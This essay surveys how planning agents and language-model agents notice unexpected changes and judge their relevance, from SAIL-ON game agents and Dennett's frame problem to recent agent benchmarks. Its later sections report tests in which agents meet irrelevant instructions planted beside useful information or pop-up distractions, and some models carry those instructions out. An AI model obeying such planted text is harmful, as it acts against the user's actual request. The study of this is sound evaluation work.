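Aharoni, Benyamin and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Novelties in Numeric Planning*, use a more sensitive check. Their agent compares the predicted and observed values of every variable after each action. If cutting a tree now yields half a log instead of a whole one, the agent can detect this at the first tree, before a shortage of wood ruins its plan. It then relearns what the action does using regression, a standard way of fitting formulas to data. The check doesn't depend on the goal, so it also picks up unexpected values that are irrelevant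 to the task.

The repair shows how hard it can be to decide what is relevant. In an example from Aharoni and colleagues, an action that used to add 1 to a variable x₁ now adds x₂ + 1. Only x₁ has an unexpected value, so their simplest method treats it as the only relevant variable. But the agent can't learn the new rule without looking at x₂, which behaved as predicted. Including every variable solves this, but the agent then needs more data. Aharoni and colleagues therefore also test a version that chooses whichever approach fits the observations best. These methods all assume that the agent can see the whole state of the world and that nothing happens by chance.

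### HYDRA's consistency checks

In noisier worlds, predictions are rarely exactly right, so an agent has to decide which discrepancies to take seriously. *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) describes HYDRA, a planning agent for CartPole, Science Birds and the pogo-stick task. Chao and colleagues adapted HYDRA for their military simulator, where aircraft must destroy a target while avoiding missiles.

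HYDRA compares the states it expected with the states it observed and calculates an inconsistency score:

C = Σ γ^i × (distance between the observed and expected states at step i).

Small errors build up over time, so the factor γ, which is between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. If C exceeds a threshold, HYDRA tries changes to its model until the predictions fit the observations better. A general check includes every variable in the model, while a focused check includes only some.

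Chao and colleagues compared only the end of each battle, because the simulator's timing was too irregular for a step-by-step comparison. They monitored only five things: the status of friendly aircraft, the locations of those aircraft, the status of enemy entities, the status of neutral entities, and news reports that the mission had destroyed something it was forbidden to fire on. They also weighted the discrepancies, so that unexpectedly losing an aircraft counts for more than misjudging how much damage a target can take.

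They say that comparing every variable would be ideal for catching inconsistencies but would take too much computation. This argument is more convincing for repairing the model than for detecting the change. Comparing 50 pairs of numbers is not much harder than comparing five. But if a repair can raise or lower any of five values, there are 1,000 possible sequences of three changes, and with 50 values there are a million. An agent could therefore monitor many variables while considering repairs to only a few, although it would then notice some changes it couldn't explain.

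The designers of a focused check decide what matters before they know what will change. Chao and colleagues used their knowledge of the mission to choose the monitored variables and the possible repairs by hand. A change that affects none of the five monitored items does not alter the score, even if it has other effects.

In the pogo-stick task, Mohan and colleagues also have HYDRA put off exploring until it has tried to make the pogo stick and talk to the traders. If it still can't make one, it explores other rooms, opens chests and tries to mine unfamiliar objects. As long as its usual plan works, it leaves chests unopened, even if they contain useful materials.

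## The case for noticing a change before judging it

HYDRA leaves chests unopened as long as its usual plan works, so it never learns what was in the ones it passed. Any agent that investigates only after harm occurs will have similar gaps in its knowledge. An agent with broad detection notices every change it can observe, whether or not its score has moved, and then decides which changes deserve a response.

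### Judging relevance takes knowledge

An agent can't tell whether an unfamiliar object matters until it knows something about it, which is why Muhammad and colleagues put the judgment of relevance after detection and characterization. In one of their tests, a fence appears around the crafting table just as the agent has gathered all its ingredients. At first the agent has only an unknown name where it expected air. It adds the fence to its list of materials, and it assumes that it can break any material it doesn't know to be unbreakable. It can work out that it has to break through the fence to reach the table only after these steps.

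The best reply is that an agent can often cope with a change without understanding it. Musliner and colleagues conclude from their own SAIL-ON agent that very general strategies work well without a model that explains the novelty. Their agent can treat a new kind of object as a possible tool, try it out, and prefer it if it makes an action take less effort. If a block doesn't break after repeated attempts, the agent leaves it alone without working out why. In Angry Birds, if it sees no pigs but the game hasn't ended, it shoots at anything.

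With these tactics, an agent can skip much of the characterization, but it still has to detect changes. It can't try out a new object it hasn't detected. Its tactics for stubborn blocks and missing pigs don't require it to detect anything new, but they start only after something has gone wrong.

### Opportunities that cause no failure

A robot that monitors its plan for failures checks whether it can still carry out the remaining steps. Borrajo and Veloso (2021), in *Computing Opportunities to Augment Plans for Novel Replanning during Execution*, point out that such a robot will miss changes that would allow a better plan. In their example, a robot needs three documents that it is carrying in a locked briefcase. It has no key, so it plans to collect copies from three different rooms. Picking up a document has an action cost of 1, and moving to another room has an action cost of 10.

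Once the robot has the first copy, the rest of its plan costs 22. If it then finds the key, it can take the other two documents out of the briefcase for a total cost of 2. But the old plan still works, so a robot that checks only for failures would walk on to the next room.

Borrajo and Veloso also supply the best reply, because their robot catches this opportunity without monitoring everything. It draws up a watch list in three steps:

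1. Work backwards through the plan, noting what each step achieves.
2. Find other actions that would achieve the same things but were impossible at the start because some condition was false.
3. List the missing conditions that none of the robot's own actions can bring about.

In the example, the only condition on the list is having the key. When a listed condition becomes true, the robot makes a new plan and switches to it if it takes less effort than the current one.

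Borrajo and Veloso tested this on problems with 5 to 40 documents and rooms, in which the robot saw a new object after every action. A robot that replanned after every change took about ten times as long overall, but its plans cost almost the same. When the key turned up early, the watch list cut the cost of the original plan by 80 to 90%.

A watch list is limited to things the agent already understands. The robot knows what keys do and is unsure only whether it will find one. The short door in the grid example could go on a watch list if the agent's model allowed for a door in that wall. But an agent that had never heard of axes could not list one, because no action in its model would require an axe. Watch lists therefore work for opportunities that someone foresaw, whereas novelties are by definition changes that the designers did not prepare for.

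### Changes that matter later

Which changes are relevant depends on the agent's job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Frame Problem* gives the example of a robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard. The robot can now fill the cup, which matters if it is making tea, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, it needs to attend to the patch of shelf where the cup stood. A robot that does both jobs can't safely discard a fact just because its present job doesn't require it.

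Muhammad and colleagues make a similar point about tools. An agent may not need an axe in one task, but in a later task the axe might be the only thing that can break certain materials.

Repetition can also make a change worth acting on. The axe recipe that Musliner and colleagues advise ignoring isn't worth using within a single game, but suppose the axe takes ten steps to make and saves four steps per game. If the agent could keep the axe from game to game, the total saving would exceed ten steps in the third game.

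The agent also has to remember what it noticed. Muhammad and colleagues' agent stores its knowledge at three levels. It erases the lowest level at the end of each task, keeps the middle level while it repeats the same task, and reserves the top level for knowledge that holds across different tasks. If its knowledge of the axe never reaches the top level, noticing the axe early won't help with a different task.

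The best reply is that the agent can look for an axe when it needs one. If the axe is still lying there, the agent has lost little by ignoring it. Noticing it early helps only if the axe may be gone later or would take more effort to find. Exploring early also takes time. Muhammad and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that stops to experiment may run out of time and fail its task, though they expect the experiments to be worthwhile if the agent repeats the task or needs the novelty elsewhere.

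SAIL-ON's trials can't show how often an early discovery helps with a different task, because each trial used only one task and ended with a reset.

### Explaining a later failure

Suppose a cleaning robot's battery starts draining faster than usual. If the robot recorded last week that someone had laid a thick carpet, it can check that likely cause first. If it ignored the carpet because it could still drive over it, it has to search for the cause from scratch.

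Icard and Goodman (2015), in *A Resource-Rational Approach to the Causal Frame Problem*, give some mathematical support for this. They consider an effect with two possible causes and calculate how much information an agent loses by leaving one cause out of its reasoning. Averaged over many settings, the agent lost at most 0.36 bits when predicting whether the known cause would produce the effect. The loss was 0.92 bits when the effect had already occurred and the agent had to diagnose whether the known cause was present, because an agent that knows of only one cause will tend to attribute every occurrence of the effect to it. The diagnosis figure assumes a 5% chance that the effect occurs by itself.

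But a more accurate diagnosis doesn't always lead to a better decision. In another of their examples, someone sees Mary wearing cycling gloves and guesses whether she has her bicycle with her. She might be wearing them only because she has lost her usual gloves. In one version, taking this into account lowers the probability that she has her bicycle from about 95% to 67%, so the sensible guess is still "yes".

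Icard and Goodman even find that ignoring the lost gloves can help an agent that guesses at random in proportion to its beliefs. An agent that ignores the gloves says "yes" 95% of the time and is right about 66% of the time, while one that considers them says "yes" 67% of the time and is right only 56% of the time. This advantage depends on the odd way of guessing, since an agent that always chose the more likely answer would do equally well with either belief.

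A record of earlier changes is therefore most useful when different causes call for different responses. If the carpet is draining the battery, the robot should plan shorter trips, but if the battery is worn out, the battery needs replacing.

### Dennett's robots

The case for broad detection has so far rested on the assumption that noticing a change takes little effort. The strongest objection is that checking everything for relevance could then take forever. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrates this difficulty in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) with a story about three robots.

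The first robot, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knew this, but it didn't realize that the bomb would come along with the battery.

The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the consequences of an action before taking it. The bomb explodes while it is still deducing them. R1D1 has just proved that moving the wagon won't change the color of the walls, and has started a proof about how often the wheels will turn.

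Their next robot, R2D1, can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but it sits outside the room doing nothing. When the designers shout at it to act, it answers that it is busy ignoring thousands of consequences it has found to be irrelevant, and that it adds each one to a list. It is still listing them when the bomb goes off.

Dennett uses the story to introduce the frame problem, a name that originally meant something narrower. In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were trying to describe actions in mathematical logic. A formula stating that painting a box changes its color doesn't imply that the box stays where it is, so that needs another formula. According to the Stanford entry, a world with M actions and N properties generally needs almost M × N such formulas, or nearly 100,000 for 100 actions and 1,000 properties.

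Logicians have largely solved the logical frame problem, but philosophers still disagree about the wider problem of relevance: how can an agent act on what is relevant without first considering everything that isn't? McCarthy (1985), in *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels*, wanted to keep the name "frame problem" for the logical problem and favored calling the general one the "prediction problem". Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, reports that other AI researchers, including Hayes, denied that the philosophers' problems had any connection with the original.

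The story of R2D1 shows that a relevance test doesn't save time if the agent has to apply it to every item. R2D1 may have labeled every consequence correctly, but it still ran out of time. Dennett concludes that we need an agent that "genuinely ignores most of what it knows" without examining each thing first.

The story is a thought experiment about one badly designed robot, so it can't establish that relevance tests would fail in every design. Dennett himself thinks they may well be a good idea, though not for a system that reasons only by deduction from a list of facts.

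R2D1 is still working through the consequences of its own plan when the bomb goes off. Nothing in the room has changed unexpectedly, so the story is not about detecting changes. The consequences of a plan are endless, but an agent receives only a limited number of observations at any moment and can compare each with what it expected. The objection therefore applies to working out what every change might lead to, but not to noticing that the changes have occurred.

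### A reply to Dennett

In *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem*, Shanahan and Baars (2005) call the design of Dennett's robot "absurd" because the robot works through a long list one item at a time. They propose an architecture in which many specialized processes run at once and compete to broadcast their results to all the others. When someone looks at an inkblot, for example, a process that is always checking for elephant shapes responds if the blot resembles an elephant, so the person doesn't have to consider a face, then a butterfly, and so on. Each process can rate its own relevance, and the one with the highest rating broadcasts its results.

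They also describe a program called MAC/FAC, which finds analogies in two stages. A fast, crude filter first picks a few candidates from a large memory, and a slower method then compares them in detail.

This answers the worry about time well, but it leaves open how a process would determine its own relevance. Shanahan, who also wrote the Stanford entry, acknowledges a similar gap there. A search engine can find every page that mentions bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but it is unclear how a system would work out that it should search for bananas and mandolins.

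Miracchi (2020), in *Updating the Frame Problem for AI Research*, suspects that the difficulty goes deeper because computers respond to the form of information and not to its meaning. A guest should bring something to a colleague's dinner whether the invitation comes by email, by post or in conversation, but it is hard to list the surface features that all invitations share. The example is less convincing now that language models can recognize an invitation in almost any wording. But they learned this from a great many examples, and there are none to learn from when something is truly novel.

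No process can look specifically for something nobody has seen before, but an agent could check for any mismatch between what it predicted and what it observed, without knowing the cause.

### Cheap detection and selective investigation

That suggests a middle position. The agent compares everything it observes with what it expected and records the mismatches, which is cheap. It investigates a mismatch, which is expensive, only if the expected gain exceeds the cost:

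p × L > c.

Here p is the probability that the change is relevant, L is the loss that investigating would prevent if the change is relevant, and c is the loss that investigating itself causes.

In the grid example, the old agent loses 90 points when the keys are swapped. Suppose the agent notices something odd about the keys and can investigate by giving up one point. If there is a 2% chance that the oddity matters, the expected gain is 0.02 × 90, or 1.8 points, so the agent should investigate. If the chance is 1%, the expected gain is only 0.9 points, so the agent should carry on without investigating. The break-even probability is 1/90, or about 1.1%.

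Investigating 100 such oddities uses 100 points. If two of them matter, the agent saves 180 points, but if only one does, it saves 90 and would have done better not to investigate.

This calculation assumes that investigating always reveals the truth, that the agent can then avoid the whole loss, and that it would otherwise lose all 90 points. Changing these assumptions moves the break-even point a long way:

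| Situation | Loss that investigating prevents, on average, if the change matters | Break-even probability at a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent would otherwise lose everything | 90 | 1.1% |
| The same, but investigating finds the answer only half the time | 45 | 2.2% |
| The agent would notice the problem at the door and fetch the right key for 5 points | 5 | 20% |
| The agent would lose everything in each of ten runs | 900 | 0.11% |

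An agent that recovers quickly from failures has much less reason to investigate a change in advance, which favors waiting for a plan to fail. But novelties are lasting by definition, so an agent can face the same change many times, and this gives it much more reason to investigate.

Icard and Goodman apply a similar rule to deciding which known facts to consider. They choose the simplified model that minimizes the information lost plus a penalty for using the model. In one example, an agent estimates today's weather from observations on earlier days. When each day in the model added a penalty of 0.02 bits, the best model never included more than three days in the settings they tried, even though in principle any earlier day could matter.

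Detection also has limits, because an agent can detect only departures from what it expects. In Dennett's example, a sandwich-making robot can't be surprised by mayonnaise as hard as concrete unless it expected the mayonnaise to spread. When an independent team tested Muhammad and colleagues' agent on 180 novel scenarios, the agent never raised a false alarm but detected only 84.5% of the novelties. It caught nearly all the new kinds of objects, but only about two-thirds of the changes to the properties of familiar ones. For example, it missed a change to the material of the boundary walls because it had no expectations about what they were made of.

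Muhammad and colleagues expected their agent to detect every novelty, until an outside team showed them what they had left out. Other designers who try to detect everything may likewise not know how much they have missed.

A more sensitive detector doesn't solve this, because it also raises more false alarms, and the agent loses a point for each one it investigates. The SAIL-ON scores did not always discourage false alarms. When Musliner and colleagues removed a detector that produced semi-random false alarms in Science Birds, their agent raised fewer of them, but its share of correctly detected trials also fell. They concluded that the false alarms had helped its detection score because the test contained so much novelty.

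### Where the probability could come from

The agent needs a value for p to do this calculation, and it isn't obvious where it would get one for something it has never seen. Estimating this probability must also take less effort than investigating, or the agent might as well investigate.

An agent could estimate the chance that a change matters from how often earlier changes did, but this treats all changes as alike. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way of estimating probabilities from few cases, an agent that has seen n changes, all harmless, puts the chance that the next one matters at 1/(n + 2). If overlooking a change that matters loses 90 points and investigating a change loses 1, the agent would stop investigating after 88 harmless changes. It would then ignore a new key even if all 88 changes were repainted walls, from which it can learn very little about keys.

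Grouping changes by type helps only if the agent picks the right groups and has seen a fair sample of each. Published tests can't supply that sample because researchers chose which changes to include. The estimate of p would be about 4% from *NovelCraft*'s novelties and close to 100% from Dannenhauer and colleagues' changes.

McCarthy doubted that such probabilities exist. Dennett quotes his discussion of a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two. Someone who hears the puzzle suggests walking to a bridge half a mile upstream. McCarthy argued that the situation in the puzzle has no probability, so it is hard to take seriously the probability of a bridge given that situation. An agent in a real river valley can at least ask how common bridges are, but only because it already knows about bridges.

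Even knowing the exact probabilities might not be enough. Dennett imagines that R1D1 knows the exact probability of every detectable effect of its actions, including a 0.997 chance that the bomb will stay on the wagon when the wagon moves. R1D1 still has to find that figure among all the others before the bomb goes off.

Icard and Goodman's method doesn't avoid the problem either. They measure a simpler model's loss of accuracy against the full model, which takes too much computation for the agent to use and leaves out things the agent has never encountered. The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a more general form of this objection. According to the Stanford entry, he argued that limiting what an agent considers doesn't solve the problem unless someone can say how to draw the limit.

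However, an agent may not need an exact probability. In the grid, it only has to judge whether p is above or below about 1%, and a rough guess is often enough. It could also use a fixed share of its time, perhaps one step in twenty, to investigate the unexplained changes closest to its planned route. It would then rank changes by distance instead of assigning each one a probability, but it would miss a distant change that mattered.

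The loss L is just as uncertain for an unfamiliar change. If the agent estimates L from its own score, it will assign zero loss to any harm the score leaves out.

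## Relevant and irrelevant changes in tests of language-model agents

Most of the agents described so far work toward a score or a formally defined goal, but a language-model agent gets its goal in ordinary language. A large language model reads the request and chooses actions, such as typing a command, clicking a button or calling a tool (a program that does one job, such as sending an email). Since 2025, researchers have built many tests in which such an agent comes across something unexpected while it works.

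Suppose a user asks an agent to book a train to a conference. If the train company cancels the chosen train, the agent should find another one. If an advertisement for hotels pops up, the agent should ignore it and continue booking. If the agent sees in the user's inbox that a hospital has cancelled an appointment scheduled for next month, the booking isn't affected, but the user would probably want to know. These situations require different abilities, and an agent may have one without the others.

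### Gaia2

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) scores the first two abilities separately. Meta first released the benchmark in September 2025, with the software it runs on, described in *ARE* (2025). Gaia2 simulates a smartphone with 12 apps, including email, a calendar, shopping and taxis, and has 800 human-written scenarios.

Each scenario is a graph of events, such as the user's request, a friend's reply or a cancelled taxi. An event happens at a set time or once certain other events have happened. The simulated clock keeps running while the model generates a response, so the situation can change before the agent acts. By default, the agent gets a notification when an email or message arrives, or when someone changes a calendar entry, order or ride. It has to look for other changes, such as a new product in the shop.

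In the "Adaptability" scenarios, the agent carries out a request and reports to the user, and then something happens as a result of what it did. In an example from the *Gaia2* conference slides, a user wants calls with Kaitlyn and Adelaide. After the agent has arranged both, Adelaide cancels and Kaitlyn moves her call to another day. The user's original request already tells the agent to update the calendar if either person reschedules, and to email anyone who cancels to ask about a new time. Froger and colleagues require every Adaptability request to state what the agent may do if such an event occurs. The scenarios therefore test whether an agent follows a conditional instruction when the condition comes true, not whether it notices something that nobody foresaw.

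For the "Noise" score, the researchers take 160 of the scenarios and add random tool failures, changes to the inputs that tools accept, and irrelevant events such as spam emails. An agent can safely ignore only the irrelevant events, because a broken tool needs a response, but the score doesn't separate these two kinds of change.

The table gives the percentage of scenarios that some of the models completed. "Execution" scenarios mainly require many actions in the right order.

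| Model | Execution | Adaptability | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 69.2 | 40.4 | 35.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking | 62.1 | 42.1 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 39.8 | 31.2 | 17.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 34.2 | 24.0 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 28.1 | 16.2 | 6.9 |
| Grok-4 | 8.8 | 4.4 | 15.6 |

Models that score higher on Adaptability usually score higher on Noise too. Across the paper's 14 model settings, the correlation between the two scores is about 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. But Noise correlates just as strongly with Execution, at about 0.92, so the most likely explanation is that better models do better at most things. Still, a model can be better than another on Adaptability and worse on Noise. On Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard*, DeepSeek-v3.1 matches Gemini 2.5 Pro on Execution and scores far higher on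 Adaptability, but slightly lower on Noise. The leaderboard's newest entry dates from September 2025, so it doesn't cover models released since then.

Comparing the same model at different noise levels is a better way to measure the effect of noise. On the same 160 scenarios, Claude 4 Sonnet completed 31.2% without noise, 35.0% with low noise, 23.8% at the default level and 8.1% at a high level. These figures don't show how much of the loss came from irrelevant events and how much from broken tools.

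Princeton's leaderboard *Robustness on GAIA* scores how well agents keep their accuracy on an older benchmark when researchers introduce faults, structural changes or reworded prompts. The most robust agent scores 0.98 but has an accuracy of only 37.8%, while some agents with accuracies above 70% are slightly less robust. Most agents lose more accuracy from a reworded prompt than from a structural change.

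Agents in Gaia2 can also run out of time while thinking, as Dennett's robots did with the bomb. In the "Time" scenarios, the agent has to act within a few minutes. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting completed none of them, but completed 34.4% when its thinking time didn't count.

### When the tools change

Other tests change the tools themselves. *MCPEvol-Bench* (July 2026) starts with 123 real servers that supply tools to language models and applies 11 kinds of edit to the tools. It reports that, of the 12 models tested, even strong ones such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did significantly worse after the edits. In one case, an agent originally got a perfect score by asking a ticket tool for all trains between two cities. The edited description included an instruction to look up station codes first. The agent noticed the change and followed the instruction, but it then searched for trains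 between only two stations and did worse.

In that example the agent can read about the change. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a harder benchmark, ToolQA-D (2025), in which the names, inputs and behavior of tools change without notice to the agent. When test designers change one tool by hand, the rest of a simulated shop or airline can become inconsistent with it. To address this, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Stay Still*, represent the data and tools as a connected graph, so that one edit carries through to everything that depends on it.

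An agent can easily miss a change that produces no error message. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) cites an experiment by Kraishan, who put faults into tools and found that agents flagged plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors. Agents that wait for their plan to fail before looking for changes can easily miss these faults too.

Most of these tests measure a drop in performance. *Δτ-Bench* (October 2026) comes closer to measuring regret. It simulates a company whose departments keep updating their own tools, and compares the agent's behavior with the most efficient known way to do each task with each version of the tools. *Δτ-Bench* points out that an agent can keep completing tasks while the gap grows between what the tools allow and what the agent does with them. An agent that ignores a useful new tool is like the one that keeps to its old route after someone adds a door that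 opens a shorter one.

### Useful information that agents ignore

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested an extreme form of this kind of missed opportunity. They put the complete solution to each task where the agent was likely to come across it, then measured how often the agent saw the solution and how often it opened or ran it. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench (typing commands into a computer), SWE-Bench (fixing real software bugs) and AppWorld (everyday jobs such as managing email). The ranges cover gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a version of Command A Reasoning that the researchers had trained further.

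| Tasks | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

In AppWorld, agents almost never called a command that returned the complete solution to the task, even though the help page listed the command and described what it returned. On SWE-Bench, gpt-oss-120b was no more likely to open a file when its name included an instruction to read it first.

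An agent might have good reason to ignore such a file, which could be a trap or a way of cheating. The researchers had another model read the agents' reasoning in the runs where they saw the solution but didn't use it. That model found no runs in which an agent suspected a trap, and at most 5% in which an agent preferred to solve the task itself. On SWE-Bench, the reasoning didn't mention the solution in more than 96% of these runs. Written reasoning may leave out some of what influences a model, but the agents seem much more likely to have failed to notice the solution than to have decided not to use it.

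On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b completed 44.5% of tasks without a planted solution and 55.9% with one. When told to look for the solution file and run it, it completed 81.7%. Its regret without that instruction was therefore at least 25.8 percentage points, even though planting the solution had raised its score.

Small changes to the setup affected how often agents used the solution. Sending a message that asked the agent to reflect, at the moment the solution appeared, raised its use from 37% to 53%. More reasoning also helped. Among runs in which gpt-oss-120b saw the solution, it used it 18% of the time at the low reasoning setting and 46% at the high one. Giving agents a dedicated file-editing tool reduced use of the solution, perhaps because they went straight to editing without looking around. Engländer and colleagues also tried three ways of training a model to use what it found, and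 none worked.

The middle position in the previous section assumes that detection takes little effort. These agents received the information without extra effort, but they didn't consider it in their reasoning. However, the experiment is limited as evidence about novelty because the solution was there from the start, so nothing changed during the task, and because the researchers didn't test the leading models from Anthropic or Google, or OpenAI's strongest.

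### Staying on task

An agent that acted on everything it came across would do well in that experiment but would be easy to distract. Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, test for both problems at once. They took 89 terminal tasks, moved a necessary piece of information from each request to somewhere the agent was likely to look, and placed an irrelevant instruction next to it. In one task, the agent has to recover data from a damaged database. A note identifies the damaged file and gives the expected number of records, but it also includes an instruction to save the operating-system kernel's version to a file.

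The researchers calculate two scores. Cue utilization, U, is how often the agent completes the task after seeing the useful information, counting only tasks it could do from the original request. Distraction resistance, R, is how often it sees the irrelevant instruction and doesn't carry it out. They multiply the two to get task alignment:

T = U × R.

These are the results for five of the ten models, in percent:

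| Model | Original tasks completed | U | R | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73 | 85 | 27 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70 | 77 | 94 | 72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53 | 75 | 12 | 9 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 51 | 66 | 50 | 33 |
| Qwen-3.6 35B | 31 | 72 | 52 | 37 |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are about equally capable, but GPT-5.5 carried out most of the irrelevant instructions. It usually also finished the real task, so scoring only task completion would not have shown the difference.

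Agents were more likely to follow an irrelevant instruction when it resembled part of the task. MiniMax M2.7 resisted 88% of the instructions that had nothing to do with the task, but only 50% of those written to fit it. Across two models, putting an instruction beside useful information made agents 9 to 19 percentage points more likely to follow it. Filters that remove suspicious text didn't solve the problem. One cut the share of irrelevant instructions that GPT-5.4 mini carried out from 65% to 3%, but it also removed the useful information, so the share of tasks the model completed fell from 36% to 1%.

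In the database task, Claude Opus 4.7's stated reason for ignoring the extra instruction was that it didn't come from the user. That can't be the whole rule for what to ignore, because the useful information didn't come from the user either. It would also be a bad rule for deciding what to mention, since users don't ask about hazards they haven't heard of. The test records only whether an agent obeyed the instruction, so an agent could tell the user about it and still get full marks for resistance.

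Distractions on a screen are closer to irrelevant changes. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) has a pop-up setting. *AgentHijack* (2026) combines pop-ups, which an agent should close or ignore, with minimized windows and network errors, which it must handle. An agent that ignores distractions well can still overlook a change that matters. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026), where agents shop on websites designed to mislead them, GPT-5.1 resisted pop-ups and banners well but went on to the checkout when the price had become abnormal.

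### Changes that nobody asked about

No published test seems to isolate the third ability, mentioning a consequential change that lies outside the task. The nearest ones each lack something.

Tests of whistleblowing come closest in one respect, because nobody asks the agent for a report. *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (2026) describes evaluations in which agents can come across evidence of severe wrongdoing during an ordinary task, and some reported it. One of these, WhistleBench, varies the task's complexity, the moral framing of the situation and the agent's tools. But severe wrongdoing is unusual and dramatic, and an agent that reports it may still say nothing about a cancelled hospital appointment.

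The shopping test changes the price, which is part of the purchase and therefore part of the task. With one of the test's two prompts, GPT-4o detected the altered price and stopped in about 12% of these tasks.

In *SentinelBench* (2026), agents watch for events over a long period and send alerts the user has requested, for instance when a message mentions a fault in a payment system. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests whether agents ask for help when missing information blocks their task, so that information is relevant by definition.

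*PersonaCUABench* (October 2026) tests more recent models on requests that leave some of the user's requirements unsaid. On the information tasks, where most of these omissions occurred, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question 23.0% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 11.8% of the time. No other model exceeded 5%. Across all models, only 24% of the questions concerned something the user had left out, while 53% concerned something the user had already stated. These agents seldom ask what else a user wants, but asking about a request is different from reporting an event.

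Some tests would even penalize an agent for volunteering information. Gaia2's automatic checker requires the agent to use each tool that changes something exactly as many times as the reference answer does, and this includes the tool for messaging the user. An agent that sent an extra message about the hospital appointment would fail the scenario, although it might pass if it added the news to a message it had to send anyway. Froger and colleagues also intend the checker to be used for training, which could teach agents not to volunteer such news.

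A direct test would be fairly easy to design. The evaluator could give the agent the train-booking task many times, with a cancelled hospital appointment in half the runs and a new newsletter in the other half, and count how often the agent mentions each. Counting the newsletter mentions is necessary because an agent that reports everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

### Comparing these tests with SAIL-ON

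These results can't show whether language-model agents handle novelty better than the agents in SAIL-ON did, because the tests differ in too many ways.

| | SAIL-ON trial | Tests of language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | A series of ordinary games or levels | Usually part of one task, or nothing |
| After the change | Many more games or levels | Usually the rest of one task |
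| Goal | A fixed score | A request in ordinary language |
| Warning | The agent doesn't know what will change | Gaia2's Adaptability requests describe the possible events |
| Detection | The agent has to report novelty | Often no separate score |
| Comparison | A baseline agent | Other models, or the same model without the change |

A SAIL-ON agent learns what is normal from the series of ordinary games, but a language model's expectations come mostly from its training. Evaluators rarely know what those expectations are, so they can't easily tell whether a change is new to the model. *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (2026) notes that nobody has tested how a personal agent adapts to a changed tool when its memory and habits still reflect the old version.

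Most of the tests also don't ask the agent to report changes, so they have no equivalent of SAIL-ON's detection rate, delay or false positives. The rates at which agents saw planted solutions show only that the text reached the agent, so they aren't detection rates. SAIL-ON's reaction scores don't carry over either, because they need a baseline agent and an average over many attempts. And an agent that makes a mistake in the first half of a Gaia2 scenario fails the whole scenario, even if it would have handled the change correctly.

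Unstated goals also make relevance hard to judge. In a SAIL-ON game, a change is relevant if it affects the score. But if a train to a conference now arrives an hour later, the relevance of the delay depends on whether the user wanted to hear the opening talk, which they may not have mentioned in the request.

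## When the stated objective leaves something out

The intended objective is what the people who set the task want, including what they did not write down. A stated objective, such as a user's request or a game's score, is mis-scoped when it omits part of the intended objective. For example, a request to book a train to a conference is mis-scoped if it doesn't mention a talk the user wants to hear.

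This causes a problem for any relevance test that uses the stated objective:

1. The test counts a change as relevant only if it affects performance on the stated objective.
2. The stated objective omits something people value.
3. Some changes affect only what the objective omits.
4. These changes therefore have no measured effect, and an agent built to ignore irrelevant changes will ignore them.

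In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare an agent's reward with a contract and conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out the condition of the peas, though the buyer presumably doesn't intend to pay for rotten ones. Reward designers also leave things out, because they may not think of every circumstance, may decide that covering them all would take too much effort, or may have no way to measure what they care about.

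They also borrow an example from Amodei and colleagues that fits the third premise. A robot learns to move boxes across an empty room, and once it is in use, a vase appears in its path. The reward covers only the boxes, so the robot ignores the vase. A person hired on the same terms would walk around it, because people read unwritten terms into a contract, such as a duty not to break things.

Designers can't list the effects of a change they haven't foreseen, so novelty makes omissions more likely. But an objective that is general enough can cover an unforeseen change. If the robot lost points for breaking anything, its objective would cover the vase even though nobody expected one.

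### The new floor

Suppose a robot delivers boxes in an office building. It starts each trip with 100 points and loses one for every square it crosses. Its shortest route is ten squares long. The building manager then lays a new floor along this route, and the robot's wheels scratch it. The manager would give up 50 points to avoid the damage from one crossing. A detour of 14 squares avoids the new floor.

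| Route | Stated objective | Intended objective |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the new floor | 90 | 40 |
| Take the detour | 86 | 86 |

Crossing is still the best choice under the stated objective, so its regret is 90 − 90 = 0, but under the intended objective its regret is 86 − 40 = 46.

Using a different test of relevance doesn't help. Under the stated objective, the old route's score hasn't dropped and the best possible score hasn't changed. Under the intended objective, the old route's score has dropped by 50 and the best possible score has fallen from 90 to 86.

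An omission doesn't always lead to a bad decision. If the manager would deduct less than 4 points for the damage, crossing would still be the better choice under both objectives.

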